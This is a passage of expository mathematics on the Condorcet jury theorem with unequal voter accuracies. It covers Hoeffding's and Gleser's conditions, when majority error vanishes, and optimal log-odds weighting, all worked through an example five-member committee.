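where the constant depends on the sum p_i + p_j but not on how the two voters share it. For a fixed sum, the product p_i p_j is largest when the accuracies are equal. Moving them apart lowers the product, so it improves the group when A is greater than B and harms it when A is less than B.

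Moving the two accuracies apart makes the two voters disagree more often. When they disagree, their votes cancel and the other voters decide the outcome. This helps if a narrow majority of those others is more likely to be right than wrong.

Two such changes turn five voters at 0.7 into the example committee. Replacing a pair at 0.7 and 0.7 with 0.8 and 0.6 lowers the product by 0.01. The other three voters, all at 0.7, have A = 0.441 and B = 0.189, so the error falls by 0.01 × 0.252 = 0.0025. Replacing another pair at 0.7 and 0.7 with 0.9 and 0.5 lowers the product by 0.04. The remaining voters, at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, have A = 0.452 and B = 0.188, so the error falls by another 0.04 × 0.264 = 0.0106. Together, the two changes lower the error from 0.1631 to 0.1500.

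Both changes help here, but in general a change on the way from identical voters to a given mix can hurt. Hoeffding avoided this problem by looking for the group whose majority is least or most accurate for a given average voter accuracy. Suppose that such a group contains two voters with different accuracies, neither of them 0 or 1. If A and B differed, moving the two accuracies slightly together or apart, with their average fixed, would produce a more extreme group, which is impossible. So A equals B, and the two accuracies can be made equal without changing the majority's accuracy. Hoeffding concluded that it is enough to check groups in which some voters are always right, some are always wrong, and the rest share a single accuracy.

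With three voters, the proof can be finished by hand. Let e = 1 − p̄ be the average probability of error. Three identical voters have a group error of 3e² − 2e³. If one voter is perfect and the other two are equally accurate, with the same average error e across all three, the group error is (9/4)e². The identical group has the larger error when e is less than 3/8, or average accuracy exceeds 0.625. In that range, the other candidates have smaller group errors than both. Hoeffding's condition for three voters, p̄ ≥ 0.667, is therefore sufficient but slightly stricter than necessary.

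### The best and worst groups for a given average

Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, worked out which mix of accuracies gives the most and least accurate majority for each average. These are the extremes for five voters, with the accuracies that produce them:

| Average accuracy | Highest error | Identical voters | Lowest error |
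|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.579 (1, 1, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17) | 0.500 | 0.421 (0.83, 0.83, 0.83, 0, 0) |
| 0.55 | 0.422 (1, 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.407 | 0.230 (0.92, 0.92, 0.92, 0, 0) |
| 0.60 | 0.317 (all equal) | 0.317 | 0 (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
| 0.70 | 0.163 (all equal) | 0.163 | 0 (1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0) |

Just above an average of 1/2, the worst group gives perfect accuracy to a minority one vote short of a majority. Those voters need help from only one of the others, but the others have so little accuracy left that all of them may well be wrong. The group error is then

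(2n(1 − p̄)/(n + 1))^((n+1)/2).

(The printed result has n − 1 instead of n + 1 in the weaker voters' accuracies, which would change the average.) For averages near 1/2, the best group has a bare majority of equally accurate voters, and the others have accuracy 0, so that as little accuracy as possible is wasted.

For five voters, a group of equally accurate voters becomes the worst case at an average accuracy of about 0.571, below Hoeffding's 0.6. In a narrow band just below 0.571, the worst group has one perfect voter, and below that band it has two. Owen and colleagues conjecture, from calculations for a few group sizes, that larger groups behave similarly, with the number of perfect voters rising one at a time as the average falls through a very small range.

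An average accuracy above 1/2 does not guarantee that the majority of a small group will be right more often than a coin flip. Voters with accuracies 1, 0.28 and 0.28 average 0.52, but their majority is wrong with probability 0.518. As the group grows, this can happen only when the average is increasingly close to 1/2. If the average is exactly 1/2, the probability of error can be anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.61, even in very large groups.

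Some later statements of Hoeffding's result omit its condition. Arrhenius and Markström, for example, state that a mixed group is at least as accurate as an identical one whenever the average exceeds 1/2. The voters with accuracies 1, 0.4 and 0.2 are a counterexample. For a fixed average above 1/2, the condition holds once n is at least 1/(2p̄ − 1), so the omission matters only in smaller groups. With an average of 0.51, the condition requires at least 50 voters, or 51 if n must be odd.

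A comparison based on the geometric mean needs no such condition. Tang and Tang report that, for every k, a mixed group is at least as likely to cast k or more correct votes as a group of identical voters with accuracy p, exactly when p is no greater than the geometric mean of the p_i. For the example committee, that mean is 0.685. Applying the same rule to wrong votes shows that the committee never does better than identical voters with accuracy 0.739. Its majority error must therefore lie between 0.115 and 0.183. A single voter who is always wrong makes the geometric mean zero, which makes the guarantee trivial.

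### Comparing two mixed groups

Hoeffding's theorem compares a mixed group only with a group of identical voters. Comparing two mixed groups requires a definition of "more unequal", and the usual one is majorization. The first group majorizes the second if both have the same total accuracy and, for every k, the accuracies of the k best voters in the first group add up to at least as much as those of the k best in the second. A series of changes can then turn the first group into the second, each moving two accuracies closer together without changing their sum.

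Gleser (1975), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, proved that the more unequal group does at least as well if the average is high enough. For a simple majority with odd n, the condition is np̄ ≥ (n + 3)/2, which requires one more expected correct vote than Hoeffding's condition. With five voters, the average must be at least 0.8, so the result does not apply to the example committee.

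The extra vote comes from the two voters i and j. Together they account for at most 2 of the expected correct votes, so Gleser's condition leaves the others with an expected number of at least (n − 1)/2, the number at which they are right by one vote. Darroch (1964), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, showed that the distribution of correct votes is bell-shaped, with its peak at one of the whole numbers next to the mean. The distribution for the others therefore cannot fall between the point where they are wrong by one vote and the point where they are right by one vote. This means A is at least B, so moving any two accuracies apart cannot hurt.

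Without a condition like Gleser's, the rule can fail even where Hoeffding's theorem applies. Voters with accuracies 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a majority accuracy of 0.864. Changing the first two accuracies to 1 and 0.8 lowers it to 0.860, because the third voter is more often wrong than right. Both groups still do better than three voters who each have the average accuracy of 0.7, whose majority accuracy is 0.784. Arrhenius and Markström quote Gleser's result without its range, so this example disproves their version.

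A different condition covers the example committee. Boland and Proschan (1982), in *The Reliability of k out of n Systems*, studied machines that work when at least k of their n parts work. A majority vote has the same structure, with voters as the parts. Their theorem implies that when n is odd and every voter's accuracy is at least 1/2, making the accuracies more unequal around a fixed average never makes the majority less accurate, and the average needs no further margin above 1/2.

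The proof again reduces to showing that A ≥ B. When the others are wrong by one vote, changing any one wrong vote to a right one gives a pattern at least as likely as the original, because that voter's accuracy is at least 1/2. Each narrowly wrong pattern can be changed in (n − 1)/2 ways, and each narrowly right pattern results from (n − 1)/2 such changes, so adding up all the comparisons gives A ≥ B.

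For even n, the requirement on each voter is stricter. Boland and Proschan's example is a machine that needs three of its four parts to work, which corresponds to four voters with ties counted as wrong. Each accuracy must then be at least 2/3. Four voters at 0.85 err with probability 0.110. With the same mean but accuracies of 0.95, 0.95, 0.75 and 0.75, the error is 0.100, and with 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 it is 0.098.

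### Is this an argument for diversity?

Kanazawa presented the result as support for diversity of opinion and dissent. Arrhenius and Markström object that this is misleading. If two groups have the same average accuracy and only one is mixed, the mixed group must contain some voters who are better than that average, and its advantage comes from them. For example, three voters with accuracies 1, 1 and 0.1 never reach a wrong majority, while three voters at 0.7 do so with probability 0.216. The two perfect voters in the first group already guarantee a correct majority, so the third voter contributes nothing to its success.

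The objection seems right to me as a matter of interpretation, and a different comparison confirms it. Replacing one of five voters with accuracy 0.7 by a voter with accuracy 0.5 makes the group more varied, but raises its error from 0.163 to 0.216. Lowering one voter's accuracy without raising another's can never reduce the error of a simple majority. The theorem also treats accuracy as a single number, so it cannot represent two equally accurate voters who know different things.

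Under Hoeffding's condition, someone who knows only a group's size and average accuracy can calculate the error as if all voters were equally accurate, and the true error will be no higher. Unmeasured differences in accuracy therefore add no risk, although this falls short of an argument for diversity.

### The majority against its best member

Outperforming the average member is a weak standard, because a majority can meet it and still err more often than its best member. This happens in the example committee, where the majority's error rate is 0.15 and the best member's is 0.10. No theorem about averages rules this out. Ben-Yashar and Paroush (2000), in *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem*, likewise compare the majority with a randomly chosen member rather than the best member, when every accuracy exceeds 1/2.

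With three voters, the majority is more accurate than the best voter exactly when the product of the other two voters' odds exceeds the best voter's odds. A voter with accuracy p has odds p/(1 − p), so an accuracy of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. The majority differs from the best voter only when the other two both disagree with that voter. This helps if the best voter is wrong and the other two are right, and it hurts if the best voter is right and the other two are wrong. The condition on the odds follows from comparing the probabilities of these two cases.

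Two voters at 0.75 have odds of 3 each. The product of their odds, 9, equals the odds of a voter at 0.9, so adding them to that voter leaves the error at exactly 0.10. Two voters at 0.8 have odds of 4 each, and the product is 16, so adding them instead lowers the error to 0.072. Adding weaker voters can therefore improve on a stronger voter alone. Feld and Grofman also found this in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*. *Are two better than one?* gives a sufficient condition that extends the test to larger groups: two new members improve the majority if the product of their odds exceeds the odds of every existing member.

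In the example committee, the voters at 0.8 and 0.7 have odds of 4 and 2.33. The product of these odds is 9.33, just above the best member's odds of 9, so the three best members together err with probability 0.098, slightly less than the best member alone. Adding the last two voters, at 0.6 and 0.5 (odds of 1.5 and 1), raises the error to 0.15.

A larger group can make up for this without excluding anyone. A simple majority of nine voters, each with accuracy 0.7, errs with probability 0.099. By Hoeffding's theorem, the majority of any nine independent voters with average accuracy 0.7 is at least as accurate. It is therefore more accurate than a single voter with accuracy 0.9, even if that voter is one of the nine.

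## When is the decline exponential, when is it slower, and when does it fail?

A larger group makes up for its weaker members only if its average accuracy p̄ doesn't fall too far as it grows. Real groups may not meet this condition. For example, a panel that recruits its best candidates first must add weaker ones later, so p̄ falls towards 1/2.

If p̄ stays at least a fixed distance above 1/2, the Pinsker bound exp(−2n(p̄ − 1/2)²) guarantees an exponential decline. Suppose instead that the distance shrinks as a power of the group size, so that p̄ = 1/2 + c·n^(−a) for some positive c. Substituting this into the bound gives

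group error ≤ exp(−2c² n^(1−2a)).

For a between 0 and 1/2, the bound still tends to zero, but more slowly than any exponential. With a = 1/4 and c = 0.3, a group of 100 has an average accuracy of 0.595 and a bound of 0.165, while a group of 10,000 has an average accuracy of only 0.53 and a bound of about 0.00000002. Squaring the target error quadruples the number of voters needed, from about 650 for an error of 1% to about 2,600 for 0.01%, instead of doubling it as in the exponential case. At a = 1/2 the bound stays at exp(−2c²) however many people vote, and for larger a it rises towards 1 as the group grows.

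Arrhenius and Markström describe one way such a drift can arise. The n members of a committee share a fixed budget of working time equally, and each member's accuracy starts at 1/2 and rises in proportion to the time spent studying. Each edge then shrinks like 1/n, so a = 1. If one person with the whole budget would reach an accuracy of 0.8, three people with a third of it each reach 0.6, and their majority is right with probability only 0.648. With 101 members, that probability is about 0.52. For three members to do better than one under every budget, they must learn about three times as fast as a person working alone, for instance by teaching one another.

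If a voter's edge after study time t grows like t^s, where s = 1 is the straight-line learning curve, sharing the time among the voters gives a = s. A very large committee therefore works well only when s is below 1/2, which means its members must learn most of what they need almost at once.

### The exact condition

A useless upper bound doesn't prove that the error stays large. For that one needs an estimate of the error itself, and in large groups the central limit theorem supplies one. The number of correct votes has mean np̄ and variance V = Σ p_i(1 − p_i), and when V is large it roughly follows a bell curve. Let

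z = (np̄ − n/2)/√V,

which is how many standard deviations the expected number of correct votes lies above half. The group error is then close to Φ(−z), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. Tang and Tang review the theorem, found independently by Berry and Esseen, that limits the error of this approximation. For votes, the discrepancy is at most a constant divided by √V.

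Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, turned this picture into an exact condition. They take an infinite sequence of independent voters with any accuracies and let the first n of them vote. The group error tends to zero if and only if at least one of the following holds:

- z tends to infinity.
- From some group size on, more than half of the voters have accuracy exactly 1.

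The first condition is sufficient because Chebyshev's inequality bounds the group error by 1/z². It is also necessary whenever V grows without limit, because if z fell below some constant C infinitely often, the error would be roughly Φ(−C) or more infinitely often.

The remaining case is that V stays finite, which happens when nearly all voters are almost certain to be right or almost certain to be wrong. If infinitely many accuracies lie between 1/2 and 1, excluding 1, z must still tend to infinity. Otherwise the expected lead stays bounded along some sequence of group sizes, and there is a small but constant probability that a fixed number of these voters all err and cancel the lead. If only finitely many accuracies lie in that range, there is a positive probability that every voter with accuracy below 1 errs at once. The majority is then safe only if the perfect voters outnumber all the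 others, which is the second condition.

An example from the paper shows why the second condition is needed. The first voter tosses a coin, the next three are always right, and the rest alternate between always wrong and always right. From the third voter on, the majority is always right. But only the first voter contributes to V, and z alternates between 2 and 3. The normal approximation would give an error of up to 2%, but it doesn't apply here because the result of a single coin toss is not close to normally distributed.

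Such sequences are hard to imagine in practice, and Berend and Paroush give a simpler condition for the rest. V is never more than n/4. If at least some fixed share of the voters have accuracies between, say, 0.01 and 0.99, V is also at least proportional to n, and the condition becomes

√n · (p̄ − 1/2) → ∞.

For p̄ = 1/2 + c·n^(−a), this means a < 1/2. So for any such group, the Pinsker bound tends to zero exactly when the error does. When every voter is right with probability close to 1/2, the bound also has the right exponent, because V is about n/4, the normal tail falls roughly like exp(−z²/2), and z²/2 is about 2n(p̄ − 1/2)².

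### Better than a coin toss is not enough

A group does not necessarily become infallible as it grows, even if every member is better than a coin toss. Paroush (1998), in *Stay away from fair coins*, gives a counterexample using log-odds weights, the weights that votes get in the optimal rule. The first voter's weight is at least as large as all the other weights combined, however many voters join.

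For instance, suppose the first voter has accuracy 0.9, or odds of 9 of being right. The second voter has odds of 3, and each later voter's odds are the square root of the previous voter's. The accuracies are 0.9, 0.75, 0.634, 0.568, 0.534 and so on, all above 1/2. The product of the odds from the second voter onwards approaches 9 but never reaches it, so the first voter is more likely to be right even if all the others disagree, however many there are. The best possible rule is therefore to follow the first voter, and no rule, including majority voting, has an error probability below 0.1.

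A simple majority does far worse. The voters' edges add up to less than 1 for any n, while V grows like n/4, so z tends to zero and the error tends to 1/2. The majority errs with probability 0.135 for three voters and about 0.43 for 101. Paroush remarks that a limit of 1/2 can't be ruled out when all accuracies exceed 1/2, and this construction has that limit by Berend and Paroush's condition.

Paroush's remedy is to require that every accuracy be at least 1/2 + ε for some fixed ε > 0. Raising a voter's accuracy never makes the majority less accurate, so the group does at least as well as the same number of voters with accuracy exactly 1/2 + ε, whose majority error vanishes by Condorcet's theorem. The requirement is stricter than necessary, because the error also vanishes in Berend and Paroush's example, where the i-th voter's accuracy exceeds 1/2 by an amount that shrinks like i^(−h) with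 h < 1/2.

### Edges of c/√i, where equal weights waste the information

At the boundary, h = 1/2, voter i has edge γ_i = c/√i, with c at most 1/2. The edges of the first n voters add up to about 2c√n, and √V is about √n/2, so z tends to 4c and the error of a simple majority tends to Φ(−4c), a positive constant. With c = 1/4, the accuracies are 0.75, 0.677, 0.644 and so on, and the error levels off at 0.159.

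In Paroush's example the votes never contain enough information for certainty. Here they do. With log-odds weights and a fair coin for ties, the group error is at most ½ exp(−2 Σγ_i²). The sum of the squared edges is c²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which is at least c² ln n, so

error of the optimal rule ≤ ½ n^(−2c²).

This tends to zero, though very slowly. The table gives figures for c = 1/4, with both errors estimated by the normal approximation.

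| Voters | Simple majority | Optimal weights | Bound, ½ n^(−1/8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.175 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 10,001 | 0.160 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.159 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Under equal weights, a late voter with almost no edge adds as much noise as an early one. The optimal rule gives late votes very small weights, which reduces their noise while still using the little information they contain.

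### A few experts among coin-tossers

Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, study a more extreme version of the same waste. Out of n online workers, about n^δ are always right, for some δ between 0 and 1, and the rest toss coins. As n grows, the error of a simple majority has three possible limits:

- 0 if δ is above 1/2
- Φ(−1), or about 0.159, if δ equals 1/2
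- 1/2 if δ is below 1/2

The normal approximation explains the jump. The experts add n^δ votes to the correct answer's margin, while the coin-tossers' contribution varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of about √n, or about 100 votes when there are 10,000 workers. A thousand experts almost certainly outweigh that variation. A hundred experts leave an error of about 0.16, and ten leave one of about 0.46, although someone who could identify a single expert could follow that expert and never be wrong.

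This also limits what some writers call the miracle of aggregation, in which a well-informed minority decides the outcome because the votes of the ignorant cancel out. Those votes never cancel completely, so the informed share of the group can shrink as the group grows, but it must shrink more slowly than 1/√n.

Paroush uses the fair-coin example to explain why democracies keep some people from voting and why elders decide for some tribes. I think this explanation goes too far. Coin-tossers seriously reduce the majority's accuracy only when the square root of their number is comparable to the lead that the other voters give the correct option. In a large electorate with a fixed share of competent voters, coin-tossers slow the decline of the error but don't stop it.

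### When new voters make a group worse

In small groups, though, adding voters who are clearly better than a coin toss can make the majority less accurate. If two voters who are each right with probability 0.6 join one who is right with probability 0.9, the majority is right with probability 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.792, which is lower than the 0.9 of the single voter. Berend and Sapir (2003), in *Monotonicity in Condorcet Jury Theorem*, give a similar example with a larger group. Three voters at 0.9 have a majority accuracy of 0.972, and adding two voters at 0.6 lowers it to 0.943.

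Revel, Lin and Halpern (2021), in *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress*, state an exact test for such cases. Two newcomers improve a group of odd size if and only if the product of their odds exceeds this ratio:

P(group is right by one vote) / P(group is wrong by one vote).

When the existing members are identical, the ratio equals the odds of a single member, whatever the size of the group. Two newcomers therefore have the same break-even accuracy, 0.75, whether they join one voter at 0.9 or 301 such voters. *Are two better than one?* gives an example with newcomers at 0.6 and 0.65. Their odds are 1.5 and 1.86, and the product, 2.79, exceeds the odds of 2.33 for a voter at 0.7, so adding them improves any odd-sized group of voters at 0.7.

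The harm needn't last. If voters with accuracy 0.6 keep joining the one with accuracy 0.9, the average accuracy stays above 0.6 and the majority's error tends to zero. The group does better than the first voter alone once a little over thirty of them have joined.

Revel and colleagues study a group that recruits the most accurate of n candidates, whose accuracies are spaced evenly between 0 and 1. The best group size is between about 17% and 50% of the candidates, and their simulations suggest roughly a quarter. So adding candidates with accuracies down to about 0.75 still helps, even though the top candidates are almost infallible.

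Revel and colleagues also ask when the single best voter beats everyone voting together. The answer depends on a slower drift toward 1/2 than the powers of n above. If p̄ = 1/2 + b√(ln n/n), the Pinsker bound becomes n^(−2b²), which falls only as a power of n. If the accuracies come from a distribution that extends to 1 without concentrating there, the best of n voters errs with probability of order 1/n. The whole group therefore wins when 2b² > 1, or b is above 0.71. For accuracies spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, their theorem shows that the best voter wins when b is below about 0.41. It doesn't determine which wins between these values, because the Berry–Esseen theorem is too coarse to estimate group errors much smaller than 1/√n. The normal approximation suggests a crossover near b = 0.58, which for 10,000 voters is an average accuracy of about 0.518.

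All these comparisons assume that someone knows which voters are more accurate. Ben-Yashar and Paroush drop this assumption in *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem*. They prove that if every accuracy exceeds 1/2 and n is odd and at least 3, the majority is more accurate than a member picked at random. Unlike the result from Hoeffding's theorem, this one needs no further margin in the average accuracy. The majority of a randomly picked subcommittee of odd size, at least 3, is also more accurate than a random member.

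Berend and Sapir extend this to subcommittees of every size. When no accuracy is below 1/2 and a coin settles ties, a larger random subcommittee is at least as accurate as a smaller one. Adding a random member to an odd-sized subcommittee doesn't change its accuracy, while adding one to an even-sized subcommittee raises it unless every committee member's accuracy is 1/2. In the example committee, a random member is right with probability 0.70, a random trio with probability 0.79 and all five together with probability 0.85. A group can improve its accuracy by shrinking only if it knows who its best members are.

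### Accuracies that are themselves random

Condorcet's limit claim, that the error vanishes as the group grows, is often described as robust. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025), for example, has it holding for unequal voters under mild conditions on their accuracies. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asks how likely such conditions are to hold. In the basic version, each voter's accuracy is an independent draw from the same distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The question is then how probable it is that the resulting sequence meets Berend and Paroush's condition. Only the mean of the distribution matters:

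- With a mean above 1/2, the group error tends to 0 with probability 1.
- With a mean below 1/2, the group error tends to 1 with probability 1.
- With a mean of exactly 1/2, the probability that the group error tends to 0 is zero.

The error can vanish even when p̄ tends to 1/2, but only if the edges add up to much more than √n. If the accuracies are drawn independently with mean 1/2, the central limit theorem implies that the sum of the edges is a random number of order √n, which can be positive or negative. So z doesn't tend to infinity.

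If the accuracies are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, z in a large group is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.71. The majority is then worse than a coin toss in half of these groups and reaches 0.9 accuracy in only about 3.5% of them. The one voter in ten with an accuracy above 0.9 doesn't prevent this, because just as many voters have an accuracy below 0.1.

The result still holds when voters have different distributions, as long as the total variation distances or KL divergences of those distributions from a common distribution with mean 1/2 have a finite sum. A further theorem by Romaniega Sancho allows means above 1/2. Under some conditions on the spread of the accuracies, the limit claim still fails with probability 1 if the total excess of the means over 1/2 grows no faster than √n.

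Romaniega Sancho treats a mean of 1/2 as the neutral assumption before any evidence about the voters, and concludes that one should expect the theorem to fail unless there is evidence of competence. The mathematics is sound, but the assumption is much less neutral than it seems. Independent draws from a distribution with mean 1/2 fix the average accuracy of a huge population almost exactly at 1/2, so the assumption expresses a strong belief about the voters rather than ignorance.

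In the paper's contrasting case, all voters share one accuracy, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the theorem holds with probability 1/2. That probability is also 1/2 if the mean of the distribution is unknown and equally likely to be above or below 1/2. Raising the mean from 0.5 to 0.501 raises the probability that the theorem holds from 0 to 1, but with widely spread accuracies, a typical group would need about 900,000 voters for its error to fall to 1%.

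## How much is gained by weighting votes by accuracy?

When the voters' accuracies are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a simple majority does no better on average than a coin toss, however many people vote. Someone who knew each voter's accuracy could do much better with the same votes by giving accurate voters more weight and reversing the votes of those who are usually wrong.

### The log-odds rule

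Suppose the votes are in, some for yes and some for no. If yes is correct, the probability of these votes is the product of p_i over the yes-voters times the product of 1 − p_i over the no-voters. If no is correct, p_i and 1 − p_i trade places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is

(product of p_i/(1 − p_i) over the yes-voters) / (product of p_i/(1 − p_i) over the no-voters).

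Both answers are equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' theorem this ratio equals the odds that yes is correct, and the group should choose yes when the ratio exceeds 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so this rule is equivalent to giving voter i the log-odds weight w_i = ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)), adding up the weights on each side, and choosing the heavier side. The rule picks the more likely answer for every possible set of votes, so no other rule has a smaller group error.

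A voter with accuracy 0.5 gets weight zero, and one with accuracy below 0.5 gets a negative weight. A negative weight counts the vote for the other side, so a voter with accuracy 0.2 is as useful as one with accuracy 0.8.

Several people found this rule independently. Lloyd Shapley proved it in 1979, and Nitzan and Paroush published it for group decisions in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman report in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984) that engineers and computer scientists already knew the mathematics, for instance from William Pierce's 1961 thesis on building reliable digital systems from redundant parts. Berend and Kontorovich trace the rule back to Neyman and Pearson's 1933 work on statistical tests. Machine learning researchers call it naive Bayes.

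The example committee's weights are 2.20, 1.39, 0.85, 0.41 and 0. The next three members together weigh 2.64, which is more than the best member's 2.20, but if any one of them sides with the best member, the other two lose. The rule therefore follows the best member unless the next three all disagree. It errs in two cases:

- The best member is right and the next three are all wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.0216.
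- The best member is wrong and at least one of the next three is wrong too, which has probability 0.1 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.0664.

The group error is 0.088, compared with 0.10 for the best member alone and 0.15 for a simple majority.

The optimal rule can never do worse than the best member or the simple majority, because following either one is among the rules it is chosen from. Adding voters can't raise its error either, since they can always be given zero weight. Under a simple majority, adding the last two members to the best three raises the error, but with log-odds weights, adding the member with accuracy 0.6 lowers it from 0.098 to 0.088.

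### Weights can be rough, but rules change in jumps

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the voting rule, so the logarithm can have any base. (Shapley and Grofman say they use natural logarithms but print base-10 values, which gives the same rule.) Much cruder weights can also give the same rule. In the example committee, weights of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 are equivalent to the log-odds weights because the same sets of members win.

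Shapley and Grofman consider a group with accuracies 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either strong member alone errs with probability 0.100, and a simple majority of the group errs with probability 0.123. The optimal rule follows the two strong members when they agree and the majority of the three weaker members when they don't, which reduces the error to 0.073. Weights ranging from 0.26 for each strong member and 0.16 for each weak one to 0.47 and 0.02 all produce this rule.

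A small change in one member's accuracy can change the best rule for the group. In a group with accuracies 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best rule is to follow the third member. If the first member improves to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority. The switch happens when the first member's accuracy reaches about 0.61, where the product of the first two members' odds of being correct equals the third member's odds. The set of winning coalitions changes abruptly at that point, although the weights vary smoothly with accuracy.

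A voter's log-odds weight doesn't depend on who else is in the group. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, call this quite counterintuitive, but relate it to the familiar fact that the final probability in Bayes' theorem doesn't depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. Each vote is a piece of evidence with a fixed strength. The voter's influence on the outcome does depend on the other members, so a voter with accuracy 0.7 can decide every outcome in one group and have no effect in another.

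A simpler choice is to make the weights proportional to the edges γ_i. In the example committee, this produces a tie when the members at 0.9 and 0.6 oppose those at 0.8 and 0.7. If a coin settles the tie, the group error is 0.093, slightly above the 0.088 under the optimal weights. The ratio between the two rules' errors can be arbitrarily large, because under edge weights two fairly good voters can outvote a nearly perfect one. But the difference seems to stay small, and Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that it never exceeds 1/16. It can get arbitrarily close to 1/16 with three voters, one who is always right and two with accuracies very slightly above 0.75. The two together outweigh the first, and they are both wrong with probability close to 1/16.

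If one answer is more likely before the vote, the rule adds the logarithm of that answer's prior odds to its total and does not change the voters' weights. A prior probability of 99% adds ln 99 = 4.60. The example committee's weights add up to 4.84, so it can overturn the favoured answer only if all four of its informative members vote against it.

### The exact error and the product bound

The argument for the rule also gives a formula for its error. Let P(x) be the probability of a pattern x of right and wrong votes, and let Q(x) be the probability of the opposite pattern, with right and wrong exchanged. Someone who sees the votes but not the truth can't tell these two patterns apart. If yes is correct, one of them has occurred, and if no is correct, the other has. The log-odds rule bets on the likelier pattern and errs when the less likely one occurs, so each pair of opposite patterns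 adds the smaller of its two probabilities to the group error. Summing over all 2^n patterns counts every pair twice, which gives

group error of the optimal rule = ½ Σ min(P(x), Q(x)).

The earlier version of Berend and Kontorovich's paper omits the factor ½ from this identity. If we leave out the coin-tossing member of the example committee, the pattern in which only the best member is right has probability 0.0216, and the opposite pattern has probability 0.0336. The pair contributes the smaller of these, 0.0216, to the error.

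The identity and the bounds below that begin with ½ assume that a coin flip settles ties. If ties count as wrong, each tied pair contributes both of its probabilities, and the ½ must be removed from those bounds.

The exact sum still has 2^n terms, but a simple inequality collapses it. The smaller of two positive numbers is at most the square root of their product. And the product P(x)Q(x) is the same for every pattern, because each voter contributes p_i to one of the two probabilities and 1 − p_i to the other. The sum of the square roots is therefore 2^n equal terms:

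group error ≤ ½ ∏ 2√(p_i(1 − p_i)) = ½ exp(−Σ D(1/2‖p_i)).

This is the product bound. Kontorovich and Avital (2024), in *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error*, credit it to Gao, Lu and Zhou's paper on crowdsourcing and to a 2019 paper by Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings. For the example committee, the five factors are 0.6, 0.8, 0.917, 0.980 and 1, and the bound is 0.216, about two and a half times the true error of 0.088. The Markov bound for the simple majority of the same five people is far worse.

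The bound is exact for a pattern that is as likely as its opposite, and very loose for one that is much more likely than its opposite. It is therefore weakest when one voter is almost infallible. A single voter with accuracy 0.9999 errs with probability 0.0001, but the product bound is 0.01. When a single voter's error probability is small, the bound is roughly the square root of that probability.

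Kontorovich and Avital extend the bound to voters who are better at recognising one answer than the other. For example, a radiologist might detect 95% of tumours but clear only 65% of healthy patients. The bound then uses the average of the two rates, 0.8, as p_i, so the radiologist contributes the same factor as a voter who is 80% accurate on both answers. The optimal rule gives this radiologist's verdict of "no tumour" a weight of ln(0.65/0.05) = 2.56, but gives "tumour" a weight of only ln(0.95/0.35) = 1.00, because the radiologist raises many false alarms and misses few tumours.

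If one answer has prior probability θ, the ½ in front of the product becomes √(θ(1 − θ)). The bound is loose when θ is near 0 or 1. With θ = 0.99 and voters who all guess at random, it is about 0.10, but always choosing the more likely answer has an error probability of only 0.01.

### What one voter is worth

In the product bound, each voter adds a separate KL term, D(1/2‖p_i), to the exponent. For the example committee these terms are 0.511, 0.223, 0.087, 0.020 and 0, so the most accurate member contributes about 60% of the total. A voter with accuracy 0.9 lowers the bound as much as 25 voters with accuracy 0.6, although the rule gives the more accurate voter only 5.4 times the weight of each of the others. These ratios differ because the weight determines how much a vote counts against other votes, not how much the voter lowers the bound.

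The exchange rate applies to what a voter adds to a large group, not to small groups on their own. The product bound is 0.3 both for twenty-five voters of accuracy 0.6 and for a single voter of accuracy 0.9, but the twenty-five voters err with probability about 0.15 and the single voter with probability 0.10.

A voter with accuracy p below 1/2 contributes as much as a voter with accuracy 1 − p, because D(1/2‖p) doesn't change when p and 1 − p are swapped. In the earlier group of 60 voters at 0.9 and 40 at 0.2, the simple majority errs with probability of about 0.0005. Log-odds weights reverse the votes of the 40 voters at 0.2, and the product bound on the error is then about 3 × 10^(−18). Ignoring those 40 voters would give a bound of about 2 × 10^(−14).

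The same effect makes the optimal rule accurate for the group whose accuracies are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The factor 2√(p(1 − p)) averages π/4, or about 0.785, over that range. With 20 such voters of known accuracy, the optimal rule's error therefore averages at most ½ × 0.785^20, or 0.4%, while a simple majority's error averages 50% if ties are broken by a coin flip.

### Why the exponent improves

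Dividing the total by n gives an exponent per voter that one can set beside the two exponents for a simple majority, the KL exponent D(1/2‖p̄) and the exact exponent J. When the average accuracy is at least 1/2, they come in a fixed order:

D(1/2‖p̄) ≤ J ≤ average of the D(1/2‖p_i).

For the example committee these are 0.087, 0.098 and 0.168.

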